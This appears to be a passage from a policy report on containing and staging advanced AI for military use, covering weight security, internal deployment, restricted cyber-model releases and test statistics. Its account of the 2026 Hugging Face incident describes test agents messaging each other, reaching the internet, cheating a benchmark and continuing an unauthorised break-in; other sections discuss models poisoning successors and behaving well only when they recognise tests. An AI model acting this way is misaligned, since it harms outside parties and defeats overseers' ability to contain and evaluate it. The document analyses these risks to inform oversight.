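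Harris and Harris also want the research itself to take place at a remote, closely watched site. They accept that some researchers may not want to move there, but suspect that many of the best would, because they see the work as a calling. But that probably depends on whether they could do similar work elsewhere without the surveillance.

Much of the disagreement about security is over which potential thief matters most. The cheaper standard may be enough if the main worry is a terrorist group using a model to help make biological weapons, but it is not enough if the worry is a rival state, because a state that steals the weights could field the model while its original developer is still testing it. Harris and Harris point out that such a theft would eliminate the developer's lead in training.

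Some of their evidence is hard to check. They rely heavily on anonymous interviews and black out many passages, and they say Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. One of their more specific findings suggests that developers have neglected cheap protection. Former special forces operators who toured a data centre described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

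Most of these costs come from keeping a foreign state out. Disconnecting test machines from the internet, limiting a model's tasks and monitoring its actions are also expensive, but they don't require a new power station. A developer could therefore contain a system's own actions long before it could protect the weights from a superpower.

### What a model does before release

A model may be in use inside a company even if it is never released to the public. Companies first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Internal versions can also have fewer restraints. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request and often use for research.

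Much of this work is on AI itself. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's approved code by May 2026, and by August they completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The paper's many co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, so some people inside AI companies share these concerns.

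Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release and uses it only internally. Staff use it to write training software, choose data and grade answers for the next model, which passes its tests and goes on sale. If the older model has a hidden flaw, it may have passed the flaw on through the data it chose or the grades it gave, and the flaw could then affect the public even though the older model was never released. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" its successors in this way.

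The same problem affects the proposal to give armed forces only narrow capabilities drawn from a contained general system. If the contained system writes the code for a supply-planning tool, the tool carries the system's work into the military. Developers can forbid the system to do such work, which sacrifices much of its value, or check everything that leaves the laboratory. A short program that people can read is easier to check than another large model.

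Outsiders can see little of this. California, New York and the European Union have rules asking developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use, but coverage is uneven. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examines a proposed US federal law that regulators could enforce only once a company releases a system. It also finds signs that the EU's AI Act covers systems a company puts into service for its own use, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

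Companies can reasonably object that detailed reports would help competitors and thieves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests publishing summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. Chan and colleagues want reports to include how a company decides to widen internal use, as well as any resulting incidents. Such a decision works like a stage gate inside the company, and outsiders may not currently know whether a company has one.

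### The 2026 incident at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of containment involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several models could hack, and these models had fewer safeguards than its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents that should have worked separately and offline instead communicated with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chan and colleagues report that the tests involved roughly 1,200 agents.

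The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

No person told the agents to attack these companies. The agents were looking for ways to pass the test, which had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that group. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but carried on because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score it. The break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and at least one paused until another agent told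 it to go ahead.

The isolation had failed well before July:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first known message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opened an incident and began repairs |
| 8 July | Agents had restored their communication and internet access |
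| 10–13 July | Agents obtained Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to discover the activity |

Almost ten weeks passed between the first message and the discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. The leaders who handled the repairs in early July did not know about the messages between agents, or did not understand them, so they allowed the hacking tests to resume.

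OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It also promised more isolated sandboxes, less internet access, tighter control of weights, and much more computing power for monitors that read a model's reasoning. It says it will slow capability development when its safeguards need time to catch up. The delay shows that a leading company can interrupt training during a race, at least after a public failure.

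Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people understand the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore leaves out May and June, when the isolation first broke down.

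Smaller signs had appeared before 2026. Harris and Harris describe an earlier test of OpenAI's o1-preview model in which the testers had set up the environment incorrectly. The model used the mistake to get the answer without solving the task as intended. An unnamed laboratory also told Harris and Harris privately that its leading model had got much further out of a contained environment than its researchers expected. These cases caused no reported harm, but they gave developers reason to expect that a more capable model would find mistakes in its test environment.

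### Whether isolation failed or was barely tried

The July tests were only lightly contained when measured against the five restrictions. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared internal service that did. The task was hacking, so the agents had a reason to look for weaknesses and the skill to use them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI's most worrying tests had less protection than an ordinary customer's conversation.

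The reason for this was that testers must remove the safeguards that make a model refuse if they want to know the most it can do. But they can still keep an alarm that alerts them when the model leaves its assigned task. OpenAI also reached its conclusion about the public safeguards in hindsight, and nobody can repeat the events of July to check it.

This suggests that nobody had tried the strict isolation that Harris and Harris or Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The incident shows that a partial barrier with a convenient exception can fail against many capable agents. It is much weaker evidence about machines with no connection outside the laboratory. Successful containment also rarely makes the news, so we cannot tell from the known cases how often containment fails.

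Lack of effort does not fully explain the failure. OpenAI has money, security staff and strong commercial reasons to avoid such an embarrassment. Its security team found and closed some of the weaknesses in early July, but the agents had found new ones by 8 July. Fixing weaknesses one at a time is a poor defence against a system that can search for them faster than people can. Warnings also never reached the right leaders, which is a common problem in large organisations. A government laboratory would be at least as prone to it, especially if secrecy kept its teams from talking to each other.

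The fourth premise therefore holds only under certain conditions. A developer can probably contain the actions of today's models by physically separating the test machines from other networks, monitoring every test, and giving someone the authority to stop the work at the first unexplained connection. Protection against a determined superpower is years away, if it is possible at all. Harris and Harris also doubt that any laboratory could contain a true superintelligence with its own goals for long, so isolation can provide time to study a system but not permanent safety.

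Even the achievable version of isolation is inconvenient. OpenAI gave its test machines access to the shared service so that models could install software for their tasks. In a fully separated laboratory, staff would have to inspect each piece of software and carry it in. If each package took a day and a project needed 20, one after another, the work would take almost three weeks longer. A team with a month to prepare a model for the Pentagon would have a strong reason to ask for an exception.

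## Deploying only narrow capabilities

Armed forces still need capabilities they can use while a general system stays in an isolated laboratory. The fifth premise is that narrow capabilities would have enough military value for them to accept this arrangement for now. But people use "narrow" for at least three different arrangements, and a limit that is easy to check in one can be almost impossible to check in another.

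### Three meanings of "narrow"

A single-purpose model has one function because its developers trained it for nothing else. A network that marks vehicles in satellite images can't draft a letter or break into a computer, whatever input it receives. The army's own testers can confirm this limit because they can have a copy of the model and see everything it produces. The model may still do its job badly or be used for a bad purpose.

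A restricted general model keeps all its abilities, but its developer blocks some of them. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or give accounts only to approved people. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* covers a model the company sells to vetted organisations. The public version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with tighter safeguards. The blocked abilities remain a risk because a user might get round the filter, an official might order the filter removed, or the model might use those abilities on its own. Outsiders can attack the filter, but one failed attack doesn't show that all others would fail. Only the model's operator can see which restrictions are switched on.

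A developer can also keep the general system and deliver only a product it made, such as a software patch, an antenna design or a mathematical proof. Users then can't ask the system for anything else. The product could still have a flaw, which could be deliberate if the system is misaligned. An experienced programmer can check a ten-line patch by reading it. If a proof is written in a formal language, a small program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. But the program confirms only the stated claim, so a proof that a drone's software never steers it across a boundary doesn't establish what the drone does inside the boundary.

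A military can get the same function in any of these forms. To remove security flaws from its software, a navy could buy a scanner trained to spot one type of error, get accounts on a general model whose filters allow defensive work, or send its code to a laboratory and receive patches. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) allows something close to the last option, which it calls a "managed service". A security firm's staff use the model, and the customer gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed. OpenAI offers its partners a similar arrangement. The security firm still has access to a restricted general model, although the customer does not.

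### Drexler, Aguirre and Bengio

The idea of getting the benefits of advanced AI from limited systems predates the current military debate. The engineer Eric Drexler developed one version, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictures AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited resources and then stops. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can become as capable as any superintelligence without containing a single agent that pursues long-term goals.

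Drexler limits the scope of each task but not its subject, so an army could use almost any service, including one that proposes battle plans. But if the army links an intelligence service, a planning service and a strike service so that each one triggers the next, the chain may behave much like the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) considers AI dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. In his view, "Tool AI" can be very capable as long as it avoids that combination and people's control over it matches its power. He would enforce this limit with hard caps on computing power and strict liability for developers who exceed it. He also wants national security agencies to help make AI tools secure, and expects such tools to be a source of defence and national power.

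This is stricter than contained development because Aguirre would not let anyone build the full combination, even in an isolated laboratory, until people have the scientific understanding and institutions to do it safely. Until then, no laboratory would have such a system to make products for the army.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and take no actions. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would answer questions with probabilities. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

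A Scientist AI could know about any subject but could not take actions. An intelligence analyst could ask it how likely a convoy is to be carrying civilians, but a commander could not put it in charge of destroying the convoy. Even so, an officer who asks which of 50 plans is most likely to succeed, and then carries out that plan, has obtained much of what a planning agent would provide.

None of these proposals is a rulebook for armed forces. Applied to particular military uses, their principles would give roughly these results:

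| Military use | Drexler | Aguirre | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that follows a chosen target by itself | Yes, as a bounded task | Yes, because it is autonomous but not general | Not as a Scientist AI, which could only check the drone's decisions |
| A broad model that answers staff officers' questions | Yes, as one or more services | Yes, under human oversight and within the computing cap | Yes, if it only answers |
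| An expert-level agent that plans and runs a campaign | Only as separate services under human direction | No | No |
| A weapon designed by an isolated general system | Yes | Only if that system lacks the full combination | Yes, if people ask for the design and decide whether to build it |

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Two releases in 2026 show how restricted access works. Both involved general models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and both companies gave defenders a head start.

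Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company had no plans to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They were to use the model to search their own systems and open-source software, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

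Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview much more than what it could do. At a partner bank, for example, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, a task that has little to do with finding software flaws.

Access widened quickly. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a model of this class with safeguards for general use. On 22 May, it had written that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards to release such models. The new safeguards may have been nearly ready by then, or the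 company may have lowered its standard, and outsiders had little way to tell which.

In June, Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the newer Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those it employs, and lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). GovCon Wire reported that Mythos 5 returned first to a limited group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

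Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, each of which includes Mythos models:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems. It is open only to organisations, for up to 75 users, and government teams can apply.
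- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight software, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Applicants must prove who they are and, in most cases, let the company keep their data so it can look for misuse. The company prohibits the mass destruction of data, physical damage and extortion at every level. By late November, Mythos 5.2 started at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price. In six months, access to this class of model had expanded from about 50 organisations to any security researcher who could pass the checks, though the lowest level offered fewer functions.

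By Anthropic's count, defenders gained a great deal. Anthropic reported in the May update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Repairs were much slower. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as serious. People checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

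Some security specialists doubt the claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and complains that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing details. After five months, the security company VulnCheck could not match Anthropic's public ledger to Anthropic's claim of 421 fixed findings. The ledger listed 82 entries from one standard catalogue of flaws and 77 from another. Mozilla's fixes are harder to dismiss, because Mozilla had to repair its own code.

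### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put more of its restrictions on specific functions. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gave GPT-6 Astra the company's "Critical" cybersecurity rating, which no earlier model had received. A model can receive that rating if it can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, and the company promised it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions, with wider defensive access to follow. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that even the short delay for paying customers frustrated users,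 and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

Ordinary users therefore have a model that still has dangerous abilities, and training it to refuse is not enough by itself. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, a large improvement on the 59 per cent refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an attacker made ten independent attempts at Astra's rate, at least one would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. The true risk should be lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring.

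OpenAI also sells models specialised for cyber work. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company made by training Sol further. Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, and with 2 per cent when vetted defenders used it without the system's filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95 per cent. "Specialised" here means more capable and more willing in one field, not narrower than the general version, as an official might assume from the term "cyber-specific model".

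In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some researchers objected that the limits on defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who download open-weight models and remove the safeguards.

As in Anthropic's results, defenders found many issues but fixed fewer. Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that Daybreak had identified 858 issues in 41 open-source projects and produced 263 patches, 143 of which the projects had accepted.

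Such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. The companies also have a financial interest in approving applicants. OpenAI, for example, sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). A defence ministry that relied on a supplier to limit access would therefore depend on a company that gives up revenue when it turns customers away.

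The head start was probably months long, though nobody seems to have measured when a rival first matched Mythos Preview. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating 21 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The gap may have been shorter, because by the end of June Washington had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that experts soon recognised that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would have them before long. A restricted release can protect the public only for about as long as the head start lasts, so its value depends on how many flaws people repair in that time.

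### Four difficult cases

A tool that finds software flaws is useful for both defense and attack. The owner of a mail server can use a report on how to crash it to fix the flaw, and an enemy can use the same report to attack the server. Defenders often want a working exploit too, because it proves that the flaw is real. The Vanguard USA's account of GPT-6 Cyber illustrates this overlap. One news site reported that the model had developed exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and another reported that the project had prepared patches for 948 potential issues there.

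Because offensive and defensive cyber requests look the same, Anthropic and OpenAI check who is asking and why. This is difficult with a military customer. A cyber command may have lawful orders to attack, and the supplier may be unable to see what users ask on a classified network, as happened with the Pentagon's version of Claude. In that case, only the military's own inspectors could enforce a defensive-only limit.

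Supplying only patches avoids most of this problem. But attackers can often find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program, then attack machines whose owners have not updated them. The laboratory also accumulates a list of flaws that nobody has repaired. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. A government preparing for war might want such a list more than the patches.

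A drone's terminal guidance is a single-purpose system, and its limits are much easier to test. After an operator chooses a target, a small onboard model keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres if the enemy jams the radio link. Pruet and colleagues count late-phase targeting among the narrow applications of AI. A large commercial model would be a poor fit for this task. The Cipher Brief notes that OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides access only through the cloud, so the military can't build the company's models into weapons.

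If testers fly 300 trials and the drone never switches to the wrong target, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent in similar conditions. An enemy will try to change those conditions with smoke and decoys. The drone is also lethal, however narrow its function. If an update lets it search an area and choose a target for itself, the earlier trials don't test that function, even though the drone may look identical and use almost the same model. The restriction therefore has to specify "follow the target the operator chose", because a label such as "guidance" could cover both functions.

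An AI tool that only summarises intelligence can still have wide influence. Suppose a headquarters receives 20 summaries a day, each drawn from hundreds of reports. Anyone can confirm that the tool only writes summaries, but knowing what it left out is much harder. Links from each sentence to its source would let readers catch invented facts, but not notice that a summary had omitted a report about enemy bridging equipment.

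The staff could check the tool by rereading all the reports behind one summary in every 20. If it omits a decisive report once in 200 summaries, they will catch on average one omission every 4,000 summaries, or 200 days, and about 20 will have occurred in that time. A second tool from a different developer could read the same reports and flag differences, which would help unless both tools tend to miss the same things. A summariser is probably safe for routine reading, but in a crisis even a tool classed as narrow has much the same influence as an adviser.

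The last case is a weapon design that its human reviewers can't fully understand. Suppose an isolated general system designs a chip for a radar jammer. Engineers can build the chip and measure how well it jams, but they can't show by testing that no signal will switch it off. If the trigger were a single 64-bit pattern, finding it at a billion patterns a second could take up to 585 years. An accidental flaw would rarely be so specific, but a misaligned system, or an enemy who had tampered with it, might choose that kind of trigger.

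The laboratory has some ways to reduce this risk. It can require a design made of blocks small enough for one engineer to understand, with machine-checked proofs that each block does only what its specification allows. It can use an independently developed system to look for hidden behaviour. It can also choose an older, simpler design that performs worse. But if the laboratory releases only what people can check, it must hold back some of the most advanced products, which are the ones an armed force would want most. If it releases them anyway, the general system affects the battlefield through products nobody understands, even though no soldier uses the system itself.

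### Whether military value lies in generality

Critics of a narrow-only policy can argue that it withholds the generality that makes the new systems valuable. Pruet and colleagues think the more general models may have the greatest potential to transform security. Much of the useful work in a headquarters is answering requests that nobody foresaw. If a flood closes a road and an ally withdraws, for example, the commander may want to know by noon how this affects fuel, the air plan and the next press conference. Staff with 20 single-purpose tools would have to combine the results themselves, while one general model could draft the whole answer. OpenAI sells such models and gains if armies believe this argument, but the argument is sound on its merits.

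OpenAI's cyber models show how the boundary between narrow and general AI is blurring. In the company's August tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the general Sol model at turning known flaws into working attacks. Sol did better at searching a program freely and writing up what it found, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes too short. By November, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber outperformed the general Astra model on most cyber tasks, even when Astra did not refuse. Specialisation can improve performance, but GPT-5.6-Cyber began as a general model, so its success doesn't show that a single-purpose model could do as well.

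Single-purpose models are still likely to do well where people can measure success. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the past decade that deep learning will solve any challenge whose success people can measure, given enough computing power and data. AlphaGo, which could play only Go, reached superhuman strength in 2016. Finding mines, predicting when an engine will fail and following a target all have right answers that testers can look up. A campaign plan has no such answer, so the case for single-purpose models is weakest for the headquarters work where general models are most attractive.

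The objection is weaker still if a military can use what a general system designs without deploying the system itself. In an OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, giving navies a century of military science in a decade. Submarines that now survive by hiding might become easy to find. A navy could gain that advantage from better sensors designed by a general system that never left its laboratory. The most dramatic military benefit in the paper is therefore compatible with keeping the general system isolated, provided that people can check the designs as fast as they arrive.

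Some practitioners think general commercial models are poorly suited to war. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that the United States needs systems built from the ground up for war, where data are incomplete and enemies deceive. This is a good reason to distrust a model designed for office work in battle, but a system built for war could also be general. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. If he is right, an army that has not yet learned to use general models loses less by starting with simpler tools, although it gets less practice with general ones.

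The fifth premise therefore holds for a large part of military work, including sensing, maintenance, guidance and software repair. It is much less convincing for intelligence analysis and campaign planning, where officers will want a general model. An army that gives them one behind filters is relying on the form of narrowness that is hardest to verify and easiest for a government to remove. Under the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, the filters on a general model last only as long as officials want them, whereas a narrow model such as a vehicle detector would still be unable to plan a campaign.

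## Deciding when a system may move to the next stage

If an army wants a general-purpose model to help plan campaigns, someone must eventually decide whether the model is ready. The sixth premise is that tests and experience can guide this decision by distinguishing a system that is ready for wider use from one that only looks ready.

### The parts of a stage gate

A stage gate consists of the wider use requested, the evidence required, the person who decides, and how to return to the previous stage if the decision turns out to be wrong. Officials need to settle all four before the test results arrive, because afterwards anyone who wants the system can usually find a reason to accept a 2 per cent failure rate.

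The ladder below applies this to the corps headquarters' planning assistant from the river-crossing example. The ladder is an illustration that no armed force uses, and its numbers could reasonably be higher or lower.

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Evidence required to enter the stage | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated testing | Solve invented problems on machines with no outside connection | Checks that the isolation and monitoring work | Switch it off |
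| 2. Sealed exercises | Plan invented campaigns with real officers on a closed network | 30,000 simulated tasks without a serious failure, and attacks by a red team that assumes the model is hostile | Return it to the laboratory |
| 3. Advisory use | Propose plans at one real headquarters, with no link to other software | 300 varied exercises in which no dangerous plan got past the officers | Use the plans that the staff still write themselves |
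| 4. Limited operational use | Send supply orders for one brigade, which an officer can cancel | A year of logged advice, and a drill in which the headquarters worked without the assistant | Cut the link and return to advice |
| 5. General operational use | Send supply orders for the whole corps | A year of live results from the brigade, with a review by people outside the chain of command | Withdraw it brigade by brigade |

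The developer and a government laboratory could jointly approve the assistant's move out of stage 1, since they know most about its faults. At the later stages, the corps commander should have a veto, because his soldiers will suffer from the assistant's errors. He should not decide alone, because he also wants its help. A new version of the model would have to go back to an early stage, which is awkward when developers replace their models every few months.

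The Federation of American Scientists would start testing earlier, by requiring suppliers to take part in benchmark tests before the Pentagon awards a contract. It also points out that nobody has settled how often to retest a system already in use.

Staged release has a precedent in civilian AI. Between February and November 2019, OpenAI published progressively larger versions of its language model GPT-2 while it watched for misuse. GPT-2 was weak by current standards, and nobody could recall a version once people had downloaded it.

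### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is very unlikely if p is large, so seeing one is evidence that p is small. Testers usually take the upper bound on p to be the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

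| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Time needed at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | About 7 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 days |

The testing in the last row would take all 30 days of the Pentagon's target for a new model. Testers could finish in time only if they started on the day of release and found nothing wrong. A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300. If the developer then repairs the fault, the model has changed, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

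Even at the best of these bounds, 1 failure in 10,000 tasks, a headquarters that gives its assistant 1,000 tasks a day could see a failure every ten days. Whether that matters depends on what counts as a failure, so testers have to define a serious failure before they start counting.

Trials with people are far slower. If one exercise takes three days, 300 exercises take 900 days when run one after another, or 90 days when ten headquarters run them at the same time. The trials must also be independent. If testers make 300 trials from 30 river crossings by changing only the weather and the unit names, they may learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and the bound would then be close to 10 per cent.

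### Why the field can be worse than the test

The calculation assumes that field tasks resemble test tasks. Suppose an assistant fails on 20 per cent of tasks in which the enemy is jamming communications, and on no others. If 1 per cent of the test tasks involve jamming, its failure rate in the test is 0.2 per cent, and it has a better than even chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. In a war where 30 per cent of tasks involve jamming, it fails on 6 per cent of all tasks, six times the 1 per cent bound that the testers reported.

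A test's error rate is an average over many situations, but an enemy can look for the ones in which the assistant fails. An enemy who discovers which false report confuses the assistant can send that report every day. Running more random trials is a poor defence against this. A red team that searches for failures as hard as the enemy would is better, although it can still miss what the enemy finds.

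The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Suppose a planning assistant recognises 80 per cent of its trials, about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to in some alignment tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only 60 of 300 clean trials are then evidence of how it behaves when it takes the work to be real, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, only three trials are informative and the bound is 63 per cent. Testers can't reliably correct the bound for this, because a model may recognise a test without indicating it.

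A model that learned in training to be especially careful with exam-like questions would have the same effect on the numbers, even if it wasn't scheming. A model could also mistake a real order for an exercise, and might then accept risks it would otherwise avoid.

Developers can partly correct for evaluation awareness by suppressing it inside the model, as Anthropic did, although this interference may also change how the model acts. A headquarters could also run an assistant on its real message traffic for some months while nobody acts on the answers. This is slow and expensive because the staff must still do all the planning themselves, but it tests the assistant on the tasks it will face.

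### The Pentagon's gate for autonomous weapons

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon has had a stage gate for some weapons since 2012, when Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

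Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

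Before fielding, the officials must verify that:

- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it;
- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force;
- someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct behaviour that nobody intended;
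- lawyers have completed their review.

A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get input from the operator. The officials must also review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. These rules are nearly a complete stage gate, but the directive specifies no failure rate. Testing must meet a "sufficient standard" in view of the possible consequences, and the officials decide what is sufficient.

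The directive mostly does not cover general models. It excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so a planning assistant would be excluded. It also exempts weapons from senior review if an operator chooses the targets, even when software finds, identifies and ranks them and the operator accepts 99 of its 100 suggestions.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors, target selection and the decision to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes only tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The CSIS proposal would do more for staged development, since it would subject some general models to a review that already exists. But senior officials would have many more systems to review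 and might well review each one less carefully.

The Pentagon's plans make this gap more important. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine to envision AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine acknowledges the need for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Moving from advice to action is the step from stage 3 to stage 4 of the ladder, and the published account mentions no evidence that would justify it.

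President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December account of the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare, doesn't mention a new version. If one exists, it may have closed the gap for general models or removed the second approval, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

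Outsiders also can't judge how strict the reviews are, because they don't know whether officials have rejected any weapons. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson told DefenseScoop the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

The Pentagon has since set conditions for using a much narrower product, AI-written code. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told software teams to treat such code as unverified and to have a person review and approve any AI-made change to functions that affect safety or security. The rules took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which model and version they used, so they can find the affected code if that model later proves faulty. An isolated laboratory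 that sends software to the armed forces could adopt the same rules.

### Gates before public release

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary review before release. As Klare describes, the National Security Agency decides which systems are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may submit them for independent review so that flaws can be found before the public gets access. Developers may still release a model whatever the reviewers find, so the order provides evidence but gives no one the power to block a release. The agency is also a possible customer, and had reportedly begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos.

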